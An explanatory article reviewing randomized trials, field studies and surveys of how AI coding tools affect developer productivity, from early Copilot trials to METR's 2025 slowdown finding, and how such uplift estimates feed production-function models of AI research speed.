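# Measured productivity effects of AI tools on software and machine-learning engineers, and their use in models of AI research

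## What productivity studies measure and what models of AI research need

Since about 2022, many software developers have worked with AI tools that write code. Early tools suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. Later tools, called coding agents, carry out multi-step programming tasks on their own, changing files, running tests and correcting their own mistakes. Economists, AI companies and independent evaluators have tried to measure how these tools affect productivity, and their results range from a slowdown to a speedup of several times. A person's uplift is the factor by which AI changes their productivity, so 2x means they are twice as productive and anything below 1x means they are less productive with AI than without it.

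People who forecast AI progress also want estimates of how much AI tools raise productivity. AI companies use their own tools to build the next generation of AI, so a tool that makes researchers more productive could bring forward a better tool, which could in turn speed up the one after it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the strength of this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, anchors one version of its forecasting model to estimates of uplift. Productivity studies are a poor fit for such models. The model of Cunningham and colleagues requires an estimate of the extra research effort that each further step in AI capability brings. Most studies instead compare people who have AI with people who do not, and often those people are not researchers.

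### Four kinds of evidence

A randomized trial assigns AI at random to some people, or to some of each person's tasks. Any difference beyond random noise then comes from the AI and not from the habits of those who like using it. But randomization only protects the comparison among the people and tasks that enter the trial. If developers who depend on AI refuse to take part, or hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand, the result describes an unusual subset. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw selection effects worsen in its second developer trial, mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists further limits. Results vary with the participants' expertise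 and the tasks chosen, trials from different years are hard to compare because human performance is hard to reproduce, and trials of skilled engineers are expensive.

Field or observational studies use records of ordinary work, such as a company's output before and after it bought a tool, and can cover thousands of people. Their usual weakness is that adopters differ from everyone else. An early adopter may already have been unusually productive, or a team may adopt a tool just as it starts an easier project. Some companies address this by randomizing access among their staff, which makes the field study a trial as well.

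Self-reports come from surveys and interviews, in which respondents must estimate how the same month would have gone without AI. Their estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points, according to METR's report on its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. About 2% of the people METR emailed for that survey responded, so those who did may hold unusual views about AI. Surveys are still useful because they are inexpensive and because a company can run one on its own researchers long before anyone organizes a trial there.

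Analysts estimate productivity gains from usage logs, which record what people ask an AI system to do. They sort a sample of conversations by type of work, have a language model estimate how long each task would take with and without AI, and multiply the time saved by the share of working time spent on such tasks. METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, gives two reasons these estimates can be too high. First, people tend to use AI for the tasks where it helps most. Second, a large time saving on a memo that someone asked a chatbot to draft may not apply to the other memos that person writes.

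### Outcome measures and their arithmetic

Time per task is the most direct measure, and it works well when a person does one thing at a time and the finished product is the same with or without AI. It works badly when a developer supervises several coding agents at once, because the hours can't be assigned to a single task. The quality of the work can also change. Some developers in METR's second trial said their final work on a given task differed when they used AI.

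Other studies count output. A common unit is the pull request, a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the shared version of a program. A pull request may correct one typing error or add a major feature, so a rise in the count may only mean that developers now submit their work in smaller pieces. Lines of code are even easier to count, but harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and that developers now generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

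None of these units measures value. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the measured speedup is large, but the project hardly needed the dashboard. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to speed or value.

Studies also report the same result in different arithmetic forms. The time ratio is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without, and speed is the inverse. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, so the time ratio was 1.19 and the speed was 1/1.19, or about 0.84x, a fall of 16%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes the developers as "19% slower", which is how most people quote the result, although the 19% is the increase in time.

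The larger the time saving, the more a small error in estimating it can distort the uplift. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) converts a 50% cut in time to a 2x speedup and an 80% cut to 5x. By the same conversion, a 90% cut would be 10x. Going from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the speed, although it saves only six more minutes on a task that originally took an hour.

### Labor, computing power and research output

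Growth economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The simplest version for AI research has two inputs:

research output = labor^a × compute^(1−a)

Labor is the work of researchers and engineers, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and 1% more labor alone yields about a% more output. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Output doubles if both inputs double, but if only labor doubles and a is, for example, 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

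This formula contains an assumption about how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The elasticity of substitution expresses that ease as a number. Kwa illustrates the extremes with groceries and footwear. Butter and margarine are substitutes, so more of either is useful by itself. Left and right shoes are complements, and a second left shoe is worth almost nothing without its partner. An elasticity of 0 corresponds to the shoes, a very high one to butter and margarine, and exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the general form, which covers all these cases. With both inputs starting at 1 and carrying equal weight, it reads

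output = (½ × labor^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

The table applies it to a laboratory whose labor grows while its compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when labor grows fourfold | Output when labor grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 2x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2x | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.25x | no ceiling |
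| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.5x | no ceiling |

For a fourfold increase, the middle rows differ little. For very large increases, the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity, because any value below 1 caps what labor can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The elasticity is still uncertain. Whitfill and Wu inferred it from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute, and got 2.58 with one version of their model and roughly 0 with another, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models.

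The same concept applies to the tasks within one person's job. Suppose AI makes someone five times faster at tasks that used to fill 10% of the day. Cunningham calculates that total output rises by 8.7% if those tasks and the rest of the job are perfect complements, by 17.5% in the Cobb-Douglas case, and by 40% at an elasticity of 2, where the person gains by spending more time on the faster tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats all AI research as a set of complementary tasks, so the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.

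### Faster researchers or more of them

To put uplift into a production function, a modeler has to express it as an amount of labor. The labor multiplier does this by giving the factor by which researchers' working hours would have to increase for them to produce as much without AI as they now do with it. If a company has a labor multiplier of 4, its staff produce as much with AI tools as they would without them if each person could do four hours of work in every hour.

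A company could also get four times the labor hours by hiring, but that would be worth less than making its existing employees four times faster. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for making every existing employee faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. It uses "parallel labor acceleration" for adding employees with similar skills and knowledge. (Mythos is a model from the AI company Anthropic.) Here, "labor multiplier" means the serial kind unless otherwise specified.

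In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Two teams may make the same discovery, and the duplicate is worth almost nothing. Some steps have to wait for others, because a researcher cannot choose the next experiment before the last one has finished. Larger groups also spend more effort dividing up the work, learning from each other's results and fitting the pieces together. Making researchers faster avoids much of this because it adds no one to coordinate, although experiments still take as long to run.

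Modelers usually represent the loss with another exponent. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare imaginary companies that differ in working time, headcount and quality of staff. Their comparison roughly implies an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Both exponents are judgments rather than measurements, but they indicate the size of the loss. At 0.7, quadrupling the staff multiplies speed by 4^0.7, or about 2.6, and a company would need about seven times the staff to match the original staff working four times as fast.

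The simplest models also treat labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli notes that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and rejects this as implausible.

Survey respondents may not distinguish between working faster and having more colleagues. METR asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the second question because copies have to coordinate, but the responses did not clearly show that pattern.

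### From a task to the pace of research

Getting from a productivity study to a forecast takes a chain of four quantities, and each raises its own question.

1. Time saved on a task. How much faster does a person finish a given piece of work with AI, and would the result hold for other people, other tasks and newer tools?
2. Value of a person's output. Once people have rearranged their days around what AI does well, how much more is their total work worth?
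3. Research labor. How many extra hours of unaided research would the company need to get the same result? Individual gains are an incomplete guide here. As METR observes, they leave out changes in how a company organizes itself and any research that AI does on its own.
4. Pace of research. With a given amount of compute, how much faster does AI research as a whole go? This last factor is the R&D speedup.

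A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day on code and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same work now takes five hours, a speedup of 1.6x. If the researcher uses the free time well, and if code and other work combine in the Cobb-Douglas way with equal weights, the value of a day's output doubles (4^0.5 = 2). If every colleague gains as much and AI contributes nothing further by itself, the labor multiplier is also 2. With compute fixed and a equal to 0.5, research then goes 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast. The company could correctly report an uplift of 4x, 1.6x or 2x, or an R&D speedup of 1.4x, because each figure measures a different quantity.

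## Early trials of code-completion tools, 2022 to 2024

GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub released to the public in June 2022, was the first AI coding tool that developers adopted widely. It was a more capable autocomplete that proposed anything from the next line to a whole function. Three randomized studies measured the effects of such tools on programmers. All three predate the wide use of coding agents, so their estimates do not describe current tools.

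### Two timed trials

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, an online job market. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. The other 50 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. Each person had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read the text of a request and returned the right response. The researchers timed each person until the code first passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

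Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The paper describes this as "55.8% faster", but it means they worked about 2.3 times as fast, with an interval of 1.3 to 9 times. Participants underestimated the gain, guessing 35%, whereas the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the benefit of AI tools.

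The average completion times exclude participants who didn't finish the task. GitHub's *Research* (2022), the company's first announcement of the result, reported that 78% finished with Copilot and 70% without. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish, their slow times would make the averages understate its benefit, but the difference in completion rates could easily be due to chance. Three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

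*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial that replaced the web-server task with an equivalent closer to its developers' regular work. In June and July 2024, 96 full-time Google engineers added a service that logs messages from an imaginary product to the company's internal storage. They started from ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code, and had to update the build and test files as well as the program itself. A randomly chosen half used three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that edits code according to a written instruction.

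The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, coding hours and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, which means engineers worked about 1.27 times as fast. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it includes no effect. An unadjusted comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the AI group happened to have a larger share of heavy coders, with 44% spending at least five hours a day on code, against 28% in the other group. Heavy coders finished sooner with or without AI, so the adjusted estimate is more reliable.

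### Pull requests at three companies

The largest of the three studies measured ordinary work instead of a set task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) analyzed trials that three companies had run on their own developers to decide whether to adopt Copilot.

- Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States, from September 2022 to April 2023. It randomized some people individually and others by team.
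- Accenture, a consulting company, offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023. It also trained them and asked managers to encourage use.
- An anonymous electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in autumn 2023, but in random order. The comparison there is between teams that got the tool a few weeks apart.

After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. The table gives the estimated effect of using Copilot, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

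| Company | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise trials, so Microsoft's trial gets almost two thirds of the weight and the manufacturer's about 6%. The intervals are wide despite the thousands of participants because the weekly counts vary so much. At Accenture, developers completed at least one pull request in only 13% of the weeks on record.

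Accenture had also started an earlier trial, which it abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who stayed, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Records of who used the tool were also incomplete. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

### From the offer of a tool to its use

A company can randomize which developers are offered a tool, but not which ones use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. The group offered Copilot therefore included many developers who never tried it. Over the first 29 weeks, that whole group had 3.9% more pull requests than the group that was not offered Copilot.

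To get from there to the effect of use, economists divide by the amount the offer raised use:

effect of use = effect of offer / (share using with the offer − share using without it)

Averaged over those weeks, the offer of Copilot raised the share of Microsoft developers using it by only about 18 percentage points. Dividing the offer's 3.9% effect by 0.18 gives an effect of roughly 22% from using Copilot. At Accenture, training and managers' encouragement raised use by about 50 points, so the offer's 9.4% effect implies an effect of about 19% from use.

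The division assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. Its result applies only to those who took up Copilot because of the offer, and they may gain more or less than their colleagues would. Dividing also increases the error by the same factor as the estimate, so a noisy result remains just as uncertain. The 95% interval around Microsoft's 22% estimate runs from −21% to +65%.

Cui and colleagues got the narrower intervals in the table by using a longer record and giving more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. The weighting is reasonable, since weeks when both groups use the tool equally provide almost no evidence of its effect. But without it, the combined estimate falls from 26% to 19%, with an interval from −11% to +48%. They had not registered the analysis in advance, so the 26% is best read as one defensible estimate among several.

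The effect of offering engineers a tool suits a manager who wants to know what buying licenses will achieve in the first few months, but the effect of using the tool is more relevant to modeling an AI company whose researchers already use these tools.

### Why the estimates differ

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that every later extension to a broader population came in below GitHub's 55%.

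*Vibe Coding* also cites a laboratory study in which the consulting company McKinsey found similarly large savings among more than forty of its own developers, so the high figure was not unique to one trial.

The task explains part of the gap. A web server is a short new program with many examples online, in a language that is common in training data. A commenter under *GitHub Copilot productivity experiment*, a forum post about the result, gave these reasons for treating the result as an upper bound, and added that most programmers spend their days changing existing code, which takes more reading and thinking than typing. The post also quotes a 2022 Google comparison covering more than 10,000 employees at their normal work, in which single-line suggestions shortened the time between builds and tests by 6%.

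Paradis and colleagues emphasize the participants more, since freelancers probably vary more in skill than Google engineers. Their trial differed from the freelancer trial in its participants, task and tool, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In both timed trials, the developers worked on code that was new to them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) later timed developers on projects they had known for years, in the METR trial that found a slowdown.

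The trials also measured different outcomes. Google measured the time taken on one coding task, while Cui and colleagues measured weekly output from a job that also includes meetings, planning and reviewing other people's code. Google's 21% time saving, which is a speed of 1.27x, is therefore not equivalent to Cui and colleagues' 26% rise in output, although the figures are similar. If coding takes up half the week, making it 1.27 times as fast lets a developer get through only 1.12 times as much of the same mix of work. For all of that work to rise by 26%, coding would have to become about 1.7 times as fast. If coding sped up by less than that, developers must have shifted time toward coding or split their work into smaller pull requests.

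### Gains for less experienced developers

Cui and colleagues report in their abstract that less experienced developers gained more, but the differences they found are not statistically significant. The evidence comes from Microsoft, the only one of the three companies for which they had data on tenure and rank. Among Copilot users there, pull requests rose by 39% for developers with below-median tenure and 13% for the rest (p = 0.21 for the difference), and by 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones (p = 0.13).

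The effect of being offered Copilot differs more clearly by tenure. Among staff who got the offer, pull requests rose by 15% for newer staff and fell by 5% for longer-serving staff, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But newer staff also adopted Copilot more often, so part of this gap may reflect higher take-up rather than a larger benefit per user. The unweighted estimates of the effect of use also show a significant gap, so the strength of the finding depends on the statistical method. Tenure is also an imperfect measure of experience, because a recent hire at Microsoft may have been programming for twenty years.

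In the timed trials, a larger benefit for novices is plausible but not established. Peng and colleagues found that the time saving was about eight minutes smaller for each additional year of professional coding, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). At Google, senior engineers were estimated to gain more than others, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.71). If novices do benefit more, an average across all developers would overstate the gain for the experienced staff of an AI company.

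### What a modeler could conclude in 2024

People studying the automation of AI research used this evidence. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an interview study, cites Cui and colleagues to show that AI systems could already speed up developers. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research organization Epoch AI and, in *Automation of AI R&D*, described the effect of existing tools on software engineering as "modest but measurable". One of the eight considered a 20% to 50% improvement in their own productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound.

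A rough calculation gives a similar result. It assumes that researchers spend half the day coding and put the time saved into the same mix of work, and that research output depends equally on labor and compute in the Cobb-Douglas form. Google's estimate then gives a labor multiplier of 1.12 and an R&D speedup of 1.06x, while the much larger estimate of Peng and colleagues gives 1.39 and 1.18x. A modeler in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that code completion made AI research 0% to 20% faster, probably in the lower half of that range. However, none of the trials had tested AI researchers, and Owen warned that it was unclear how automating tasks would translate into faster progress on whole projects. The estimates also provided no basis for predicting how quickly the tools would improve.

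The measured effect of Copilot depends heavily on the unit of output, so 26% more pull requests cannot be converted directly into 26% more labor. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a later study of the same generation of Copilot, compared developers who subscribed in 2022 with similar developers from a year earlier, using their public activity on GitHub. About half a year after adoption, lines of code had risen by 228%, commits (saved bundles of changes) by 36%, pull requests by 11% and software releases by 10%. The study was not randomized, but that would not easily explain such a large difference between lines and releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each later stage, and they found that gains from coding agents shrank in a similar way.

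Pull requests are not a standard unit of work either. Before the trials, developers completed 0.86 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, mainly because changes to a client's live software have to pass more checks. A count of completed requests also does not subtract the time colleagues spend reviewing them, and Microsoft requires at least one colleague to approve each request. The count omits even more of the work in research, where someone may spend a week working out why a training run failed and then submit one small correction or nothing.

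## The 2025 METR trial that found a slowdown

In METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, developers worked on projects they already knew and could use early coding agents as well as code completion. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them time.

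### Developers, tasks and rules

The sixteen participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old, and the developers had worked on them for five years. In the podcast interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker said that participants ranked on average around third among a project's hundreds or thousands of contributors.

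METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do. Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and other improvements, split larger jobs into tasks of two hours or less where possible, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, in nearly every case by a simulated coin flip. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

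Developers could use any tool, or none, on the AI-allowed tasks. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete, but could still use ordinary search engines. Most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat assistant and coding agent, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave each participant basic training in Cursor during a half-hour call.

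After finishing a task, the developer submitted a pull request, usually had another contributor review it, and made any corrections. The trial measured the active working time developers recorded before and after review, so days spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. Because the task list existed before random assignment, splitting work into more pull requests could not improve the result.

### From task times to the 19%

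Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI equals 1 for tasks where METR allowed AI tools and 0 for the rest. Logarithms turn proportional differences into additive ones, so an extra half hour matters more on a one-hour task than on a five-hour one. The forecast is a proxy for difficulty. Developers made it before the coin flip, so the assignment cannot have influenced it, and including it removes much of the noise from comparing short tasks with long ones. β is then the average difference in log time between tasks with and without AI allowed, for tasks of equal expected difficulty.

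METR estimates that tasks took 19% more time with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. This corresponds to a speed of 0.84x, with an interval from 0.72x to 0.98x. The time ratio is e^β, so the published interval implies that β is about 0.174 (e^0.174 = 1.19), with a standard error of about 0.079. The 95% interval for β is 0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or 0.019 to 0.329, which gives time ratios from 1.02 to 1.39.

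Adjusting for task difficulty makes the slowdown smaller. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, but by chance the AI-allowed tasks were somewhat harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other tasks. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of those forecasts, 1.09, gives a slowdown of about 22%, close to the regression's estimate of 19%. Converting β to a ratio of average times assumes that AI does not change how widely times scatter around their expected value. If AI made a few tasks take much longer than expected, the average time would rise by more than 19%.

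The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers used no AI in 16% of the AI-allowed tasks for which METR had usable labeled recordings, and they used it in 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned. If those recordings are typical, the calculation that converts the effect of offering Copilot into the effect of using it would give a slowdown of roughly 24% here (19 / 0.78, where 0.78 is the difference in the share of tasks done with AI).

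Sixteen developers is a small sample, but METR randomized tasks within each developer's list, so differences in ability between developers cannot explain the slowdown. The width of the confidence interval is more debatable, because tasks done by the same person may resemble each other. Becker and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this. Most gave similar intervals, but one that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider one. Since the lower limit was only 2%, a slightly wider interval could include zero. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large average speedup for these developers, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down rather than making no difference.

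Results for individual developers are far less certain. Of the sixteen, twelve appeared slower with AI and four appeared faster. Judging by the scatter in the whole sample, about four or five would have appeared faster by chance even if AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, so the mix of results is not evidence that AI helped some participants and hindered others.

Becker and colleagues also checked whether defects in the data or choices in the analysis had produced the result.

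| Version of the analysis | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | 20% |
| Only developers with no accidentally unfinished tasks | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported time | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about later corrections to unreviewed tasks | 14% to 23% |

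On the tasks with recordings, the developers' reported times show a 24% slowdown, so misreported time does not explain the result. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the work proved too hard. If they had dropped the hardest tasks mainly when they could not use AI, the remaining AI-allowed tasks would have been harder on average than the remaining AI-banned ones. The developers told METR that they had not dropped tasks because AI was banned, and METR reached the same conclusion after reviewing the dropped tasks.

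### Where the time went

Participants recorded their screens as they worked. METR paid people to label what the developer was doing in 128 of the recordings, to within about ten seconds. It then discarded recordings with technical faults, rule violations or a length that did not match the reported time, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent that time instead on prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle more often. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up output took about 9%.

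These are shares of a longer total time. Newman (2025), who had early access to the trial and questioned its authors, accounted for this in *Not So Fast* and concluded that testing and debugging took about as many minutes with AI as without it. Developers saved some time on research and writing code, but they spent more time prompting, waiting and reviewing than they saved.

The recordings leave out much of the slowdown. METR labeled shorter recordings first, so the ones it kept average 1.1 hours, compared with 2.0 hours for the tasks in the trial. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. The labels describe what developers did on the shorter tasks, so they cannot account for the full 19% slowdown.

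### Causes with some support

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found some evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any single cause by comparing subgroups, so the five causes with some support are still tentative.

Unreliable output is one of the five factors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and still spent time reading and testing the ones they rejected. All the developers reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the solution by hand.

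The developers' expertise also left less for AI to improve. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up, but several found it valuable on unfamiliar work. One developer, who was for the first time using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in managing code), estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

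Two more causes of the slowdown relate to the projects themselves. Developers reported that AI did worse in large and complex codebases, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file. The developers also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for older data to work. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor who does not know where in the project to make a change.

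Only the fifth cause, overoptimism, explains why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. They thought AI was saving time and kept using it where it was not. They were free to stop at any time, so if they had judged its effect accurately, they would have lost only the time it took to discover the slowdown.

### The projects' quality standards

Mature open-source projects require thorough tests, documentation and consistent style, and AI-written code that works can still fail to meet these standards. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working by itself, on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff examined 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Nearly all lacked adequate tests, and most had documentation gaps or formatting faults.

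The staff estimated that repairing a solution would take 42 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for the whole task. These figures suggest that starting from the AI's attempt should have saved time, yet the trial found a slowdown. But the repair estimates were rough, and the staff had the finished human solution to compare against. A developer in the trial first had to work out what was wrong with the AI's code and whether it was worth repairing.

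These strict standards are a requirement of the work, so removing them would not have made the test fairer. Many other projects have looser standards, though, and developers there could accept more of what the AI writes. McKenzie suggested in the interview that tool makers could fix the style part of the problem quickly, because language models are good at imitating style. Becker replied that "style" here includes whether the parts of a program communicate in the right way, which affects how well the software works.

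### Practice with the tool

More than half of the participants had never used Cursor before the trial. Willison (2025), a software developer, suspected that programming with AI takes much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured people who were still learning it. As evidence, Willison noted that one of the participants who gained most from AI was also one of the most experienced with Cursor.

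Nate Rush, one of the paper's two lead authors, said in a response that Willison published that more than 90% of the developers already had reasonable experience of prompting language models. He added that participants in some earlier trials had no more practice with their tools and still worked faster with them, so inexperience alone cannot explain this trial's different result. Rush also noted that people who use AI for years may get worse at working without it, which would make AI appear more helpful in future tests only because their unaided work had become slower.

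Developers showed no sign of learning over their first 50 hours with Cursor, and the slowdown stayed similar when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks. They found a time saving of roughly 25% beyond 50 hours, but it came from a single developer. After publication, a second developer told them of a mistake in the survey and reported more than 100 hours of earlier Cursor experience. Including that person's tasks brings the estimated time saving for experienced users to about zero. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire, which the trial cannot test.

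The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports the views of Quentin Anthony, a participant who took 38% less time with AI. Anthony's explanation has more to do with habits than with hours of practice. Anthony thinks developers lose time because a model so often seems close to a solution that they keep trying after they should have stopped. In Anthony's experience, models write good test code but do poorly on low-level work such as programming graphics chips, and they become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Anthony recommends starting new conversations often, choosing a model to suit the task, and limiting the time spent with it. Anthony's speedup could easily be due to chance, and METR did not test the advice, but the problem Anthony describes matches the case of the developer who lost an hour before starting again by hand.

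### Effort and thoroughness

Developers knew when they were using AI and may have behaved differently because of it. Newman considers whether they worked unusually hard on the tasks without AI to beat the machine. Such an effect should fade as the novelty wears off, but no fading appeared. Some developers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than was sensible. Those who described their use as normal lost less time than the rest but did not save any, and Becker and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups.

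Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry. Becker and colleagues preferred it to a bonus for each finished task because a bonus might have led developers to split up their work or lower their standards. Hourly pay could have caused the slowdown only if it made developers less efficient with AI than without it, for example if they were content to sit idle while a model generated code. This remains possible, since the recordings show more idle time with AI.

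AI may also have led developers to do more within each task. When they could use it, they added 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, although a difference that large could be chance (p = 0.16). The researchers told Newman that automatically generated files distort the line counts, and that when they read the code, they saw at most a slight tendency toward more tests and comments. Developers who thought AI had enlarged their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks caused the slowdown. If some of the extra code was useful, the time ratio is still correct, but it leaves out the value of that code.

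Ease of use is harder to dismiss. Some participants found work with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer might sensibly accept a task taking somewhat longer if it required less mental effort. But the participants believed AI was also saving them time, so they did not think they were making that trade.

The trial may also have missed developers who rely heavily on AI. During recruitment, nobody mentioned concerns about having to work without AI on half their tasks, but one participant said afterward that they would not join a future trial with this requirement. The same reluctance later damaged METR's repeat of the trial.

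### Early-2025 tools in an unusual setting

Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models available, so outdated tools do not explain the result. But the tools have changed greatly since then. Newman notes that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were too new for any participant to have adopted them. In a progress report later that summer, METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting. The estimate of 0.84x therefore does not support claims about the tools of late 2026.

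The trial also does not cover most programming. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where a developer's knowledge helps less and the AI has less to break. They add that even the trial's participants might have gained from the same models with better prompts, or with a system that made several attempts at each problem and automatically chose the best.

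A forecaster can use the 0.84x figure as an old-task uplift, meaning the change in speed on tasks people chose regardless of whether they could use AI. It provides little evidence of how AI affects people who choose different work because AI makes it easy. Whether it applies to AI researchers depends on how closely their work resembles maintaining a large, familiar codebase.

### Believed and measured speed

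Before the trial ended, METR asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, to predict the result. METR gave them a detailed description of the design and the projects, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The table converts each average into a speed.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
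| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers, forecast before each task | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The experts predicted a large time saving even though METR had told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor. The true share was 44%.

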